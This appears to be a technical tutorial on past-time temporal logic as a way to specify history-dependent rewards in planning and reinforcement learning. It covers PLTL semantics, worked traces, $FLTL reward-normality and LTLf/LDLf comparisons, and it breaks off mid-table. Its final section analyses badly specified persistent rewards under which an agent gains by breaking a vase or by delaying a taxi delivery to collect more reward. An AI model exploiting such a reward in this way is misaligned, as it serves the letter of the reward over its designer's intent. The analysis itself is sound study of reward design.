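# Past-time temporal logic as a language for non-Markovian rewards

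## What is a history-based reward, and how does past-time logic write one?

A history-based reward, usually called a non-Markovian reward, depends on what has happened so far in a process and not only on its current state. Researchers study such rewards in automated planning and reinforcement learning, where a designer assigns numbers to outcomes and a program searches for behaviour that collects a high total. The standard model in both fields, the Markov decision process, bases every reward on the current state and action. To get around this restriction, *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) proposed writing the reward as a formula in a temporal logic, which has operators for earlier or later moments, and using an algorithm to translate the formula back into the standard model. The paper used past linear temporal logic (PLTL), which has operators for the past only.

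A standard example, from *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018), is a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee, but only after someone has asked for it. Suppose the state records only whether someone is currently asking for coffee and whether the robot is currently handing over a cup. On Monday a visitor asks at 9:00 and the robot brings a cup at 9:05. On Tuesday nobody asks, but the robot still brings a cup at 9:05. The state at 9:05 is the same on both days, so a reward that depends only on the current state must also be the same. If it is positive, the robot is rewarded for bringing coffee nobody asked for, and if it is zero, the robot earns nothing for good service. Rewarding the robot only when the request and the coffee coincide doesn't help either, because the robot needs five minutes to fetch the cup.

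The designer could solve this problem by adding a third fact to the state, "somebody has asked and is still waiting", and the translation into a standard model adds exactly such facts. Bacchus and colleagues describe doing this by hand as often difficult. One extra fact is enough for one robot and one drink, but *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) describes a care robot that must make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, visit all the rooms of a ward in a given order, and answer each patient's request within a time limit. It is much less obvious what that robot's state should record. If it records too little history, the rewards will be wrong, but recording more than necessary makes the process larger and slower to solve.

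### Decision processes with and without memory

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set $S$ of states, an initial state $s_0$, a set $A$ of actions, a probability $\Pr(s, a, s')$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and a reward function $R$ that assigns a real number to each state. Some papers also let $R$ depend on the action, which changes little besides the notation. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the present state alone without any loss, because neither the next state nor the reward depends on anything earlier.

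The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with distant rewards counting for less:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathsf{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \beta^i R(\Gamma_i)\right]$$

Here $\Gamma_i$ is the state at step $i$, and $\beta$ is the discount factor, with $0 \le \beta < 1$. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the value. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest value.

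A history, or trace, is the finite sequence of states from the start to now, $\Gamma(i) = \langle \Gamma_0, \ldots, \Gamma_i \rangle$. A non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP) is an MDP whose reward function takes a whole history as input, so the reward at step $i$ is $R(\Gamma(i))$ instead of $R(\Gamma_i)$. Policies then have to take histories as input too. For example, a coffee robot in an empty hallway should go to the kitchen if somebody asked for coffee a minute ago and stay put if nobody did, although the hallway looks the same in both cases.

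The next state still depends only on the present state and action, so only the rewards depend on earlier history. This restriction is optional, and *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) also lets the effects of actions depend on history, using the same logic to describe them. Histories may also include actions. Brafman and colleagues define the reward over sequences of state-action pairs and add one proposition per action to the description of a state, so that formulas can include the agent's actions.

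Thiébaux and colleagues give an NMRDP with two states. A proposition $p$ is false in $s_0$ and true in $s_1$. From $s_0$, action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.1 and action $b$ leads there with probability 0.5; otherwise the state stays the same. From $s_1$, the agent can stay or go back to $s_0$. The agent receives a reward the first time $p$ is true and never again. It therefore receives the reward at the end of $\langle s_0, s_1 \rangle$ and $\langle s_0, s_0, s_1 \rangle$, but not at the end of $\langle s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1 \rangle$, although all three histories end in $s_1$. If the reward is 1 and the discount factor $\beta$ is 0.9, an agent that keeps choosing $b$ until $p$ is true has an expected value of $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$, and one that keeps choosing $a$ has $0.09/0.19 \approx 0.47$.

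The designer of an MDP can write the reward function as a table with a row for each state. This fails for an NMRDP because there are infinitely many possible histories. The designer instead needs a finite expression that picks out an infinite set of histories, and a formula of past-time logic provides one.

### The syntax and meaning of PLTL

PLTL extends propositional logic. Each state determines which atomic propositions, such as *request* and *coffee*, are true. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). PLTL adds two operators, "previously" (⊖) and "since" ($\mathsf{S}$). If $f$ and $g$ are formulas, then so are "previously $f$" and "$f$ since $g$", so formulas can be nested to any depth.

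A propositional formula is true or false of a state. A PLTL formula is true or false of a history, and the evaluation starts from the last state, the present one. Thiébaux and colleagues give the conditions as follows, where $\Gamma(i) \models f$ means that $f$ is true of the history up to step $i$:

- $\Gamma(i) \models p$, for an atomic proposition $p$, if and only if $p$ is true in the present state $\Gamma_i$.
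- $\Gamma(i) \models \neg f$ if and only if $\Gamma(i) \not\models f$.
- $\Gamma(i) \models f \wedge g$ if and only if $\Gamma(i) \models f$ and $\Gamma(i) \models g$.
- $\Gamma(i) \models \text{previously } f$ if and only if $i > 0$ and $\Gamma(i-1) \models f$.
- $\Gamma(i) \models f \text{ since } g$ if and only if there is a step $j \le i$ with $\Gamma(j) \models g$, and $\Gamma(k) \models f$ for every $k$ with $j < k \le i$.

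The formula "$f$ since $g$" means that $g$ was true at some step and $f$ has been true at every step after that, up to and including now. "Once $f$" abbreviates "true since $f$" and means that $f$ is true now or was true at some earlier step. "Always so far $f$" abbreviates "¬ once ¬$f$" and means that $f$ has been true at every step, including this one.

At step 0 there is no earlier step, so "previously $f$" is false there for every $f$. The formulas "previously ¬$f$" and "¬ previously $f$" therefore differ at step 0, where the first is false and the second is true. The formula "$f$ since $g$" is true at any step where $g$ happens, even if $f$ is false at that step. Suppose a rule says that a door should have stayed closed since the robot left the room. The formula *closed* since *left* is true at the step when the robot leaves, even if it leaves the door open, and turns false one step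 later if the door is still open. A designer who also wants the door closed at the moment of leaving can write *closed* since (*left* ∧ *closed*).

To evaluate a since-formula nobody has to search back through the whole history, because of an equivalence:

$$f \text{ since } g \;\equiv\; g \,\vee\, \big(f \wedge \text{previously}\,(f \text{ since } g)\big)$$

The formula's truth value at each step follows from the current state and its truth value at the previous step, so we can fill in the table below from left to right, one column at a time.

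### Two formulas on a five-step trace

The coffee reward can be written in two ways. The formula *coffee* ∧ once *request* is true whenever the robot delivers coffee and somebody has asked for it by then. The formula *coffee* ∧ previously (¬*coffee* since *request*) is stricter because it is true only for the first coffee after a request. In the trace below, the robot delivers coffee at step 0 without a request, somebody asks for coffee at step 1, and the robot delivers it at steps 3 and 4.

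| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *request* | no | yes | no | no | no |
| *coffee* | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| once *request* | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *coffee* ∧ once *request* | no | no | no | **yes** | **yes** |
| ¬*coffee* since *request* | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| previously (¬*coffee* since *request*) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| *coffee* ∧ previously (¬*coffee* since *request*) | no | no | no | **yes** | no |

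The row for ¬*coffee* since *request* shows when somebody is waiting. At step 0 nobody has asked for coffee, so the formula is false. At step 1 the request makes it true. At step 2 there is no new request, but the formula was true one step ago and there is still no coffee, so it stays true. At step 3 the coffee arrives and makes it false, and it stays false at step 4 because there is no new request.

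The next row is the same row shifted one place to the right. The shift is needed because the coffee at step 3 has already ended the waiting, so the formula has to check whether somebody was waiting at the previous step. Without "previously", *coffee* ∧ (¬*coffee* since *request*) would be true only if the request and the coffee fell on the same step, and the robot would get no reward for the coffee at step 3.

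### The payment rule

A designer specifies the rewards of an NMRDP as a list of pairs $(f_1 : r_1), \ldots, (f_m : r_m)$. Each pair, a reward formula, consists of a PLTL formula and a real number. At every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far:

$$R(\Gamma(i)) = \sum_{j \,:\, \Gamma(i) \models f_j} r_j$$

Suppose the designer attaches a reward of 1 to *coffee* ∧ once *request* and a reward of 10 to *coffee* ∧ previously (¬*coffee* since *request*). The robot then receives 0, 0, 0, 11 and 1 on the trace above. The state is the same at steps 0, 3 and 4 (coffee and no request), but the rewards are 0, 11 and 1, so no function of the present state can produce them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return is $11 \times 0.729 + 1 \times 0.6561 \approx 8.68$.

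The numbers may be negative, which makes the formula a penalty. Adding the pair (*coffee* ∧ ¬ once *request* : −5) would subtract 5 from the robot's reward at step 0 and leave the other rewards unchanged.

The rule applies at every step, so the robot keeps receiving the reward for as long as the formula stays true. With the pair (once *coffee* : 1), it receives a reward of 1 at the first coffee and at every later step. To judge only the finished run within the same framework, Brafman and colleagues add an action *stop* whose only effect is to make a new proposition *done* true, rule out every action after that, and replace each formula $f$ with *done* ∧ $f$.

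### A catalogue of reward formulas

In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues listed behaviours a designer might want to reward, with a PLTL formula for each. Thiébaux and colleagues reproduce much of the list, and most of the table below comes from their paper. In the table, "previously²" means two steps ago, "once$_k$ $c$" means that $c$ was true at one or more of the $k$ steps before this one, and "always$_k$ $f$" means that $f$ was true at all of those $k$ steps.

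| Behaviour to reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| $f$, whenever it happens | $f$ |
| the first achievement of $f$ | $f$ ∧ ¬ previously once $f$ |
| $f$ at any time after a command $c$ | $f$ ∧ once $c$ |
| the first $f$ after each command $c$ | $f$ ∧ previously (¬$f$ since $c$) |
| $f$ within $k$ steps of a command $c$ | $f$ ∧ once$_k$ $c$ |
| $f_1$, then at once $f_2$, then at once $f_3$ | previously² $f_1$ ∧ previously $f_2$ ∧ $f_3$ |
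| $f$, at most once every $k$ steps | $f$ ∧ always$_k$ ¬$f$ |
| $f$ has held since an event $e$ | $f$ since $e$ |

If $f$ contains no temporal operator, the top row is an ordinary Markovian reward, so the language also covers the standard case. In the two-state example, the formula for first achievement, $p$ ∧ ¬ previously once $p$, is true on exactly the histories that should earn the reward. Here "previously once $p$" means that $p$ was true at some strictly earlier step.

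The time-limited formula excludes the present step. If a request and a coffee fall on the same step, *coffee* ∧ once$_k$ *request* is false unless there was also a request in the previous $k$ steps. Whether this is right depends on how long a step lasts. In their 1997 paper, Bacchus and colleagues also use the special case $k = 1$, where the goal $f$ must immediately follow the command $c$ and the formula simplifies to $f$ ∧ previously $c$.

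The formula for "at most once every $k$ steps" has a less visible flaw at the start of a run. The condition always$_k$ ¬$f$ requires $f$ to have been false at each of the previous $k$ steps, so it fails when fewer than $k$ previous steps exist. In the pill example, with one-hour steps and $k = 7$, the robot should get a reward for a pill if the patient took none in the previous seven hours. But if the patient takes the first pill at step 2, the robot gets no reward. Writing $f$ ∧ ¬ once$_k$ $f$ instead fixes this, because ¬ once$_k$ $f$ is true if no pill was taken in the previous seven steps, even when fewer than seven have passed.

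The printed list also contains an easy slip. Thiébaux and colleagues include a formula meant to reward the $n$th state regardless of its properties, but they print it as previously$^n$ ¬ previously *false*. By the truth conditions above, "previously *false*" is false at every step, so its negation is always true, and the formula gives the reward at step $n$ and at every step after that. Replacing *false* with *true* fixes this, because ¬ previously *true* holds only at step 0, so the full formula holds only at step $n$. A precise semantics doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it lets a reader work out what the printed formula would reward.

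### Where the idea came from, and its future-time relatives

This line of work starts with the 1996 paper, whose main result is an algorithm that turns an NMRDP with temporal-logic rewards into an equivalent MDP. In 1997 the same three researchers added a translation for processes described by variables instead of an explicit list of states. Thiébaux and colleagues compared both translations in 2006, using the first reported software for solving NMRDPs, and added a competing method based on future-time logic. Interest picked up again about a decade later. Michael Littman, a reinforcement-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 talk that designers may find it more convenient to reward temporal properties than states, and Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, rebuilt the approach on newer logics.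 De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, applied it to reinforcement learning, with an outside authority that adds rewards for obeying temporal rules. More recently, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, replaced true-or-false formulas with graded ones to give the learner denser rewards.

Most of the papers since 2017 use future-time logics, two of which matter for the comparison with PLTL. LTLf is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, applied to finite traces. Its basic operators are next and until, the future-time counterparts of previously and since. Eventually and always are defined from these. A formula is evaluated from the first step of the trace forward. For example, always (*request* → eventually *coffee*) is true of a trace if every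 request in it gets coffee by the end. To use such a formula as a reward, Brafman and colleagues treat the history so far as a complete trace and evaluate the formula on it again at every step. On the five-step trace above, the formula is true at steps 0, 3 and 4 and false at steps 1 and 2. It is true at step 0 because nobody has made a request yet.

LDLf, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013, extends LTLf with regular expressions, the pattern notation that programmers use for searching text. Its central construction is $\langle \rho \rangle f$, which means that some stretch of the trace beginning here matches the pattern $\rho$ and that $f$ is true where the stretch ends. In a pattern, a semicolon means "followed by" and a star means "repeated any number of times, perhaps none". Brafman and colleagues use it for a robot that needs permission before it enters a restricted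 area:

$$\langle\, ((\neg \textit{restr})^*;\ \textit{perm};\ (\neg \textit{restr})^*;\ \textit{restr})^*;\ (\neg \textit{restr})^* \,\rangle\, \textit{end}$$

The pattern has to cover the trace up to its end, and within it each step in the restricted area uses up one permission.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with a finite number of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. It reads a trace one step at a time. Its current state and the step it reads determine its next state, and it accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. Every LTLf or LDLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, and De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the same holds for past-time formulas.

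The DFA for *coffee* ∧ once *request* needs three states: "no request yet", "somebody has asked, no coffee now", and "somebody has asked, coffee now". Only the last is accepting. On the five-step trace, the DFA is in the first state at step 0, the second at steps 1 and 2, and the third at steps 3 and 4, which are the steps marked yes in the table. The DFA's current state is all the memory this reward requires, so an MDP whose states include it can determine the reward from its present state alone, without storing the trace.

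## Why should a reward formula look backward?

In an NMRDP, the reward at step $i$ is a function of the history up to step $i$, so two runs that agree up to that step must receive the same reward there, whatever happens afterwards. A PLTL formula cannot break this rule, because its truth depends only on the present and earlier states, however deeply its operators are nested. Thiébaux and colleagues, who prefer a future-time logic for their planner, acknowledge that PLTL "trivially enforces" the rule.

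The two-state process, in which $p$ is false in $s_0$ and true in $s_1$, can also illustrate a violation. Suppose a designer wants the agent to receive 1 at step 0 if $p$ will be true at step 1, and 0 otherwise. The history at step 0 is $\langle s_0 \rangle$ in every run, but under action $b$ the process moves to $s_1$ only half the time. The reward should therefore be 1 in half the runs and 0 in the rest, which no function of $\langle s_0 \rangle$ can achieve. Extra memory doesn't help, since it can only record what has already happened.

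The designer can still get the intended effect by giving the reward one step later. The formula $p$ ∧ previously ¬ previously *true* holds only at step 1, and only if $p$ is true there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ at step 1 has the same discounted value as a reward of 1 at step 0, so every policy keeps its value. The same method works for any condition that can be decided within a fixed number of further steps. It fails for "give the reward now if $p$ will ever be true", because no fixed delay is long enough.

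### How \$FLTL describes a payment

A future-time logic lets a designer easily write conditions on what comes next, so something else has to keep such conditions out of the rewards. The clearest case is \$FLTL, which Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney designed for planners that search forward from the initial state (*Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, 2002). Its basic formulas are propositions, negated propositions, *true*, *false* and the symbol \$, which means "the reward is received now". Larger formulas are built with "and", "or", next and until. Until is weak, so "$f$ until $g$" means that $f$ stays true up to the step before $g$ first becomes true, or forever if $g$ never does. "Always $f$" abbreviates "$f$ until *false*".

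\$FLTL deliberately leaves out ¬\$ and "eventually". Thiébaux and colleagues explain that they only need formulas that put rewards where they belong, and that these two additions would make it harder to relate a formula to a set of histories. Because the language has no ¬\$, adding a reward can never make a true formula false, so a formula sets a lower limit on rewards but no upper limit.

The truth of an ordinary proposition depends on the state. The truth of \$ depends on which histories earn the reward, but that is exactly what the formula is supposed to determine. The semantics gets around this circle in two stages. First, take any set $B$ of finite histories as a guess at the ones that end in a reward. Relative to $B$, the symbol \$ is true at step $i$ of a run $\Gamma$ if and only if $\Gamma(i) \in B$. The other symbols keep their usual future-time meanings, so every formula is now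 true or false at step 0 of every infinite run. Write $\Gamma \models_B f$ if $f$ is true there, and $\models_B f$ if $f$ is true at step 0 of every infinite sequence of states. The second stage takes all the guesses that make $f$ true everywhere and keeps only the histories they share:

$$B_f = \bigcap \{\, B \mid\; \models_B f \,\}$$

Any finite history that ends with $p$ true is the beginning of some infinite sequence, so every $B$ that makes always ($p$ → \$) true everywhere must contain that history. The smallest such $B$ contains only these histories, while the largest contains every history and would reward the agent at every step. The intersection of all such $B$ contains exactly the histories that end with $p$ true, as a designer would expect. The inventors call this a "stingy" semantics.

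The definition has an odd limiting case. The formula always $p$ contains no \$, so its truth doesn't depend on $B$, and since $p$ is false in some sequences, no $B$ makes the formula true in every sequence. By the usual convention, the intersection of an empty collection is the set of all histories. Thiébaux and colleagues consider this harmless because such a formula isn't about rewards, but under the literal definition, a designer who forgets the \$ has specified a reward at every step.

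### Two formulas that go wrong

The formula next $p$ → \$ expresses in \$FLTL the earlier bad idea of giving the reward now if $p$ holds next. For every first state, some sequence continues to a state where $p$ is true. Every $B$ that makes the formula true everywhere must therefore contain every one-state history, and so must $B_f$. By the definition, the agent receives the reward at step 0 of every run, including those where $p$ turns out false.

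The planning software gives a different result. It processes states one at a time by progression, which uses the current state to rewrite the formula into what must be true from the next step on. It grants a reward only if the formula would otherwise become false immediately. At step 0 the formula would not yet become false, so the software withholds the reward and carries the condition ¬$p$ forward to step 1. If $p$ is true at step 1, the condition fails, but the software can no longer grant the reward for step 0. The designer wanted the reward granted in only some cases, whereas the definition always grants it and the software never does.

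Thiébaux and colleagues call a formula reward-stable if the history so far alone determines whether the reward must be given for the formula to be true. The formula next $p$ → \$ is reward-unstable. They add that the same problem affects formalisms for reasoning about actions, such as the Event Calculus, whenever these describe time as a single line and need to keep the future from influencing the present.

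The other failure has nothing to do with looking ahead. Consider

always ($p$ → \$) ∨ always (¬$p$ → \$),

which is true if the agent receives a reward at every step with $p$, or at every step with ¬$p$. One suitable $B$ contains just the histories that end in $p$, and another just those that end in ¬$p$. They have no history in common, so $B_f$ is empty and the agent receives nothing. Yet paying nothing doesn't make the formula true on a run where $p$ is sometimes true and sometimes false. A formula is reward-determinate if, among the sets that make it true everywhere, there is a smallest one that all the others contain. Here there is none.

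Progression still settles on one half of the formula, depending on whether $p$ is true at step 0. If it is, withholding the reward there makes the left half false, so only always (¬$p$ → \$) remains and the agent earns a reward whenever $p$ is false from then on. If $p$ is false at step 0, the agent earns rewards for $p$ instead. For example, if $p$ means "the door is closed", a robot that starts in a room with a closed door is rewarded for open doors, and one that starts with an open door is rewarded for closed ones. Gretton, in *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, gives a shorter example, \$ ∨ next \$, which is true if the reward comes now or one step later. Progression delays the reward whenever the formula allows it, so the agent always gets the reward at the later step.

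### Reward-normal formulas

A formula that is both reward-stable and reward-determinate is reward-normal. The formal definition is that for every infinite sequence $\Gamma$ and every set $B$ of histories,

$$\Gamma \models_B f \iff \text{for every } i,\ \Gamma(i) \in B_f \text{ implies } \Gamma(i) \in B.$$

In words, $f$ is true of a run exactly when the agent is rewarded at every point where the history so far is in $B_f$, and possibly at others. Thiébaux and colleagues describe such formulas as free of "funny business", and their method allows only these.

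Both bad formulas fail this test. Let $B$ be empty, so that the agent never receives a reward. On a run where $p$ is false at step 1, next $p$ → \$ is true, but $B_f$ contains the history at step 0 and $B$ does not, so the equivalence fails from left to right. For the formula with two halves, $B_f$ is empty, so the right-hand side holds trivially. But the formula is false on any run where $p$ changes value, and the equivalence fails from right to left.

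*Semipositive LTL with an uninterpreted past operator* (Slaney, 2005) studies these properties and shows that reward-normality is decidable, meaning that a program can determine in finite time whether any given \$FLTL formula is reward-normal. The "past operator" in the title is \$, whose truth at a step depends on the history up to that step, so even this future-time language ties rewards to the past.

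Whether a formula is reward-normal is decidable, but the procedure involves constructing and comparing automata, which Thiébaux and colleagues call intricate in practice. In the worst case, they note, the test is at least as hard as deciding whether a \$FLTL formula is valid, so they don't expect any simple rule about a formula's form to identify all the reward-normal ones. Their software doesn't run the test. It raises an error if a reward formula becomes false along the way, reports the sequence of states that led there, and leaves the repair to the designer.

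This is a weak substitute. For next $p$ → \$, the error appears only on runs where $p$ is true at step 1, and a planner that explores only part of the process may never reach such a run. The formula with two halves never produces the error, because after the first step the remaining formula is a valid reward formula for one half. The error can also appear for formulas that are reward-normal. In an infinite run "next next *true*" always holds, so next next *true* → \$ is equivalent to \$ and is reward-normal. Progression nevertheless withholds the reward at step 0 and produces an error a few steps later.

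A designer can avoid all this by starting from \$ and applying only the following four operations, which Slaney proved always produce reward-normal formulas. Here $m$ is any formula without temporal operators or \$.

| Operation | Formula | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| delay | next $f$ | moves it one step later |
| condition | $m$ → $f$ | makes it depend on $m$ being true now |
| loop | $f$ until $m$ | restarts $f$ at every step until $m$ is true |
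| union | $f$ ∧ $g$ | rewards the histories of both |

"And" produces a union because each formula sets a minimum on the rewards, and both minimums must be met. The formula always ($p$ → \$) can be built from \$ with a condition and a loop with $m$ = *false*. Formulas for other rewards need rewording. The natural formula for rewarding the first achievement of $p$ is ¬$p$ until ($p$ ∧ \$), which is reward-normal but doesn't have the required form, because \$ appears to the right of "until". The safe version is ($p$ → \$) ∧ (next ($p$ → \$) until $p$), which is harder to read. Gretton later defined \$FLTL by these four operations, which excludes the two bad formulas and \$ ∨ next \$.

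### Which direction is more natural?

With that restriction in place, the case for past operators has to rest on something besides safety, and the literature turns to which formulas people find easier to write. Thiébaux and colleagues argued in 2002 that this depends on the reward. When parents give their children dessert because they have been good all day, the reason lies in the past. A promise that the children may watch a movie if they tidy their room points forward. Each reward can be put into both languages:

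| Reward | PLTL | \$FLTL |
|---|---|---|
| dessert for a good day | *dinner* ∧ always so far *good* | (*dinner* → \$) until ¬*good* |
| a movie on the first evening after tidying | *evening* ∧ previously (¬*evening* since *tidy*) | always (*tidy* → next (¬*evening* until (*evening* ∧ \$))) |

The dessert formula is plainer in PLTL. The movie formula is shorter in PLTL too, but the \$FLTL version follows the order a parent would use, as in "whenever you tidy your room, you get a movie the next evening."

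Translating between PLTL and \$FLTL by hand is risky. To reward the agent if $p$ has been true since $q$ was, Thiébaux and colleagues offer the \$FLTL formula always ($q$ → (\$ until ¬$p$)). At a step where $q$ is true and $p$ is false, this formula brings no reward, but the PLTL formula $p$ since $q$ is true, so the exact PLTL counterpart is $p$ since ($p$ ∧ $q$). Their formula for rewarding $p$ at most once every $k$ steps is also slightly off. If $k$ is 7 and the agent first achieves $p$ at step 7, the PLTL formula in the earlier catalogue grants the reward and the \$FLTL one doesn't. Thiébaux and colleagues say that there is no simple general method for translating between the past and future tenses.

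They also see a use for formulas that aren't reward-normal, because real promises are often vague. A parent may promise a treat without saying whether it will be the dessert or the movie, or promise the movie for some time next week, before it rains. A future-time language might describe decision processes in which the agent doesn't know which reward it will get or when. They planned this for later work. It would need a different way of computing rewards, since progression settles every open choice by postponing it.

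Brafman and colleagues defend future-time logic on other grounds. In model checking, which checks programs against temporal formulas, researchers use future-time logics more often and consider them more natural, especially for complicated properties. Brafman and colleagues don't extend this defence to \$FLTL, objecting that few other fields use it and that many of its formulas don't describe a reasonable reward. None of these papers tested designers on the two styles, so the claims about naturalness rest on examples and on what researchers are used to. Familiarity still has practical value, because a familiar logic already has tools and people who can read its formulas.

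### Future-time formulas on a finished history

LTLf and LDLf also look forward, but they need no counterpart of reward-normality because, under the reward rule of Brafman and colleagues, evaluation stops at the step being rewarded. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) treats both LTLf and pure-past formulas as defining sets of finite traces, and a reward based on such a set cannot depend on anything after the trace ends.

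The formula next $p$, which causes trouble inside a \$FLTL condition, is harmless here. At step 0 the history has only one state, and the agent receives nothing because in LTLf "next" is false at the last step of a trace. If $p$ is true at step 1, the formula is true from that step onward, and the agent receives the reward at every step. That is probably more often than the designer wanted, but no reward depends on a later state, so this scheme cannot express a reward given now on the condition that $p$ holds at the next step.

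Past operators alone do not guarantee that a reward depends only on what has already happened. The formula must also be evaluated on a history that ends at the step being rewarded. Suppose a designer waits for a run to finish, evaluates the formula "once $p$" on the whole run, and then rewards the agent for every step, including those before $p$ was true. The reward for step 0 then depends on later events, even though the formula looks only backward. PLTL builds in the correct endpoint, and Brafman and colleagues' rule for assigning rewards achieves the same for LTLf and LDLf.

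The first achievement of a goal $g$ looks like this in the three languages:

| Language | Formula | Where evaluation starts |
|---|---|---|
| PLTL | $g$ ∧ ¬ previously once $g$ | the present step, looking back |
| \$FLTL | ¬$g$ until ($g$ ∧ \$) | step 0 of an infinite run |
| LDLf | $\langle (\neg g)^*;\ g \rangle\, \textit{end}$ | step 0 of the history so far |

Suppose $g$ is true at steps 2 and 4 only. The PLTL formula is true at step 2 and false at step 4. The \$FLTL formula requires \$ to be true at step 2 and places no condition on later steps. The history up to step 2 matches the LDLf pattern because it has two steps without $g$ followed by one with it. The histories up to steps 3 and 4 don't match, because the pattern must end at the first $g$. All three formulas therefore reward the agent only at step 2.

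PLTL still has the advantage that a formula is evaluated starting from the step at which the reward is given. To reward $g$ whenever it happens, a designer writes just $g$ in PLTL. In LTLf, the same formula is evaluated at step 0, so it would reward the agent at every step of a run that began with $g$ and never in any other run. An LDLf formula has to move forward to the present step explicitly, as $\langle \textit{true}^*;\ g \rangle\, \textit{end}$ does. For this reason, when Brafman and colleagues rewrote the reward formulas of the earlier papers in LDLf, all twelve closed with *end*. In the 2017 version of their paper, they noted that a past-time version of LDLf could in principle replace PLTL, which would let a designer use regular expressions and still start from the present step.

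## When does a formula pay too often or for the wrong thing?

An agent collects the reward for a formula at every step where the formula is true, so a designer has to consider how long it stays true as well as what makes it true. For a goal $f$, the formula $\text{once } f$ becomes true when the agent first achieves $f$ and stays true, so the agent collects the reward at every step from then on. A formula that always stays true after becoming true is called persistent. The formula $f \land \neg\,\text{previously once } f$ is true only at the step where the agent first achieves $f$, so the agent collects the reward a single time.

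Suppose the agent first achieves $f$ at step $T$, and the designer has attached the number $r$. With once $f$, the agent receives $r$ at step $T$ and at every step after it, which adds up to

$$\sum_{i=T}^{\infty} \beta^i r = \frac{\beta^T r}{1-\beta}.$$

With the other formula it receives $r$ once, which is worth $\beta^T r$. The persistent formula is worth as much as a single reward of $r/(1-\beta)$. For $r = 1$ that is 10 if $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 if $\beta = 0.99$. The factor $1/(1-\beta)$ doesn't depend on $T$, so it also applies to expected values. In the two-state process from the first section, the value of the policy that keeps choosing $b$ rises from 0.82 to 8.2, and the value of the one that keeps choosing $a$ rises from 0.47 to 4.7. If nothing else in the process carries a reward, all policies rank in the same order under both formulas.

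The factor matters when something else also carries a reward, as is usually the case. Suppose a robot can't reach the kitchen without knocking over a vase. The designer sets a one-time penalty of 5 for breaking the vase and a reward of 1 for coffee, expecting the robot to leave the vase alone. With the pair (once *coffee* : 1), a delivery is worth 10 when it happens. The robot will therefore break the vase if it can deliver the coffee within the next six steps, because $10 \times 0.9^6 \approx 5.3$.

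### Episodes that end

The equivalence holds only for infinite runs, but reinforcement learning experiments usually use finite episodes. In an undiscounted episode of $H$ steps with success at time $T$, the formula "once $f$" gives a total reward of $r(H - T)$, while the first-achievement formula gives $r$. Let $H = 100$ and $r = 1$, and suppose the agent can choose between a careful plan that always succeeds at step 50 and a risky plan that succeeds at step 5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise never succeeds. Under the first-achievement formula, the expected rewards are 1 for the careful plan and 0.6 for the risky one, so the agent should choose the careful plan. Under "once $f$", they are 50 and $0.6 \times 95 = 57$, so it should choose the risky plan. Rescaling $r$ can't make the two formulas agree, because the factor $H - T$ depends on when the agent succeeds.

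With discounting, a persistent reward that starts at step $T$ of an episode of length $H$ totals $r(\beta^T - \beta^H)/(1-\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.9$ and $H = 100$, a success at step 10 earns almost ten times as much as a single reward at that step, but a success at step 95 earns only 4.1 times as much.

A worse problem arises if the agent can influence when the episode ends, because each extra step then brings another reward. Adalat and Belardinelli's specifications for Taxi, a standard test in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives them to a destination, seem to have this problem. In the version for their graded logic, the taxi receives 30 for "eventually *at_passenger*", 100 for being at the goal and −1 for every step. The discount factor is 0.9 and episodes last at most 100 steps. "Eventually", evaluated on the run so far, means the same as "once", so after reaching the passenger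 the taxi receives $30 - 1 = 29$ at every step.

In the standard version of Taxi, a successful drop-off ends the episode, and that last step yields $100 + 30 - 1 = 129$. Waiting one step before delivering yields $29 + 0.9 \times 129 = 145.1$, so the taxi always gains by delaying the delivery. If it drives around indefinitely, the total approaches 290.

The published results are consistent with this arithmetic but don't confirm it, because other faults could produce the same figures. Adalat and Belardinelli measured task completion, which gives half the credit for the pick-up and half for the drop-off, with part of each half for getting closer. Averaged over training, the taxi scored about 53% with their graded rewards and 71% with the environment's own reward function, and they mark the policy it settled on as suboptimal. A first-achievement guard on *at_passenger* would at least remove the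 reason to wait, because delivering immediately would then bring 99, while waiting a step first would bring $-1 + 0.9 \times 99 = 88.1$.

### Response formulas on a longer trace

Response formulas reward $f$ as an answer to a command $c$. They go wrong more easily than simple goals, and whether they do depends largely on whether $f$ describes an event or a lasting fact. In the trace below, *delivery* is true only at the step when the robot hands over coffee, and *cup* is true for as long as the visitor has coffee. The visitor asks at step 1 and gets a cup at step 3. At step 5 they ask again while they still have coffee. By step 7 the cup is empty. They ask a third time at step 8 and get a fresh cup at step 9.

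| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *request* | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
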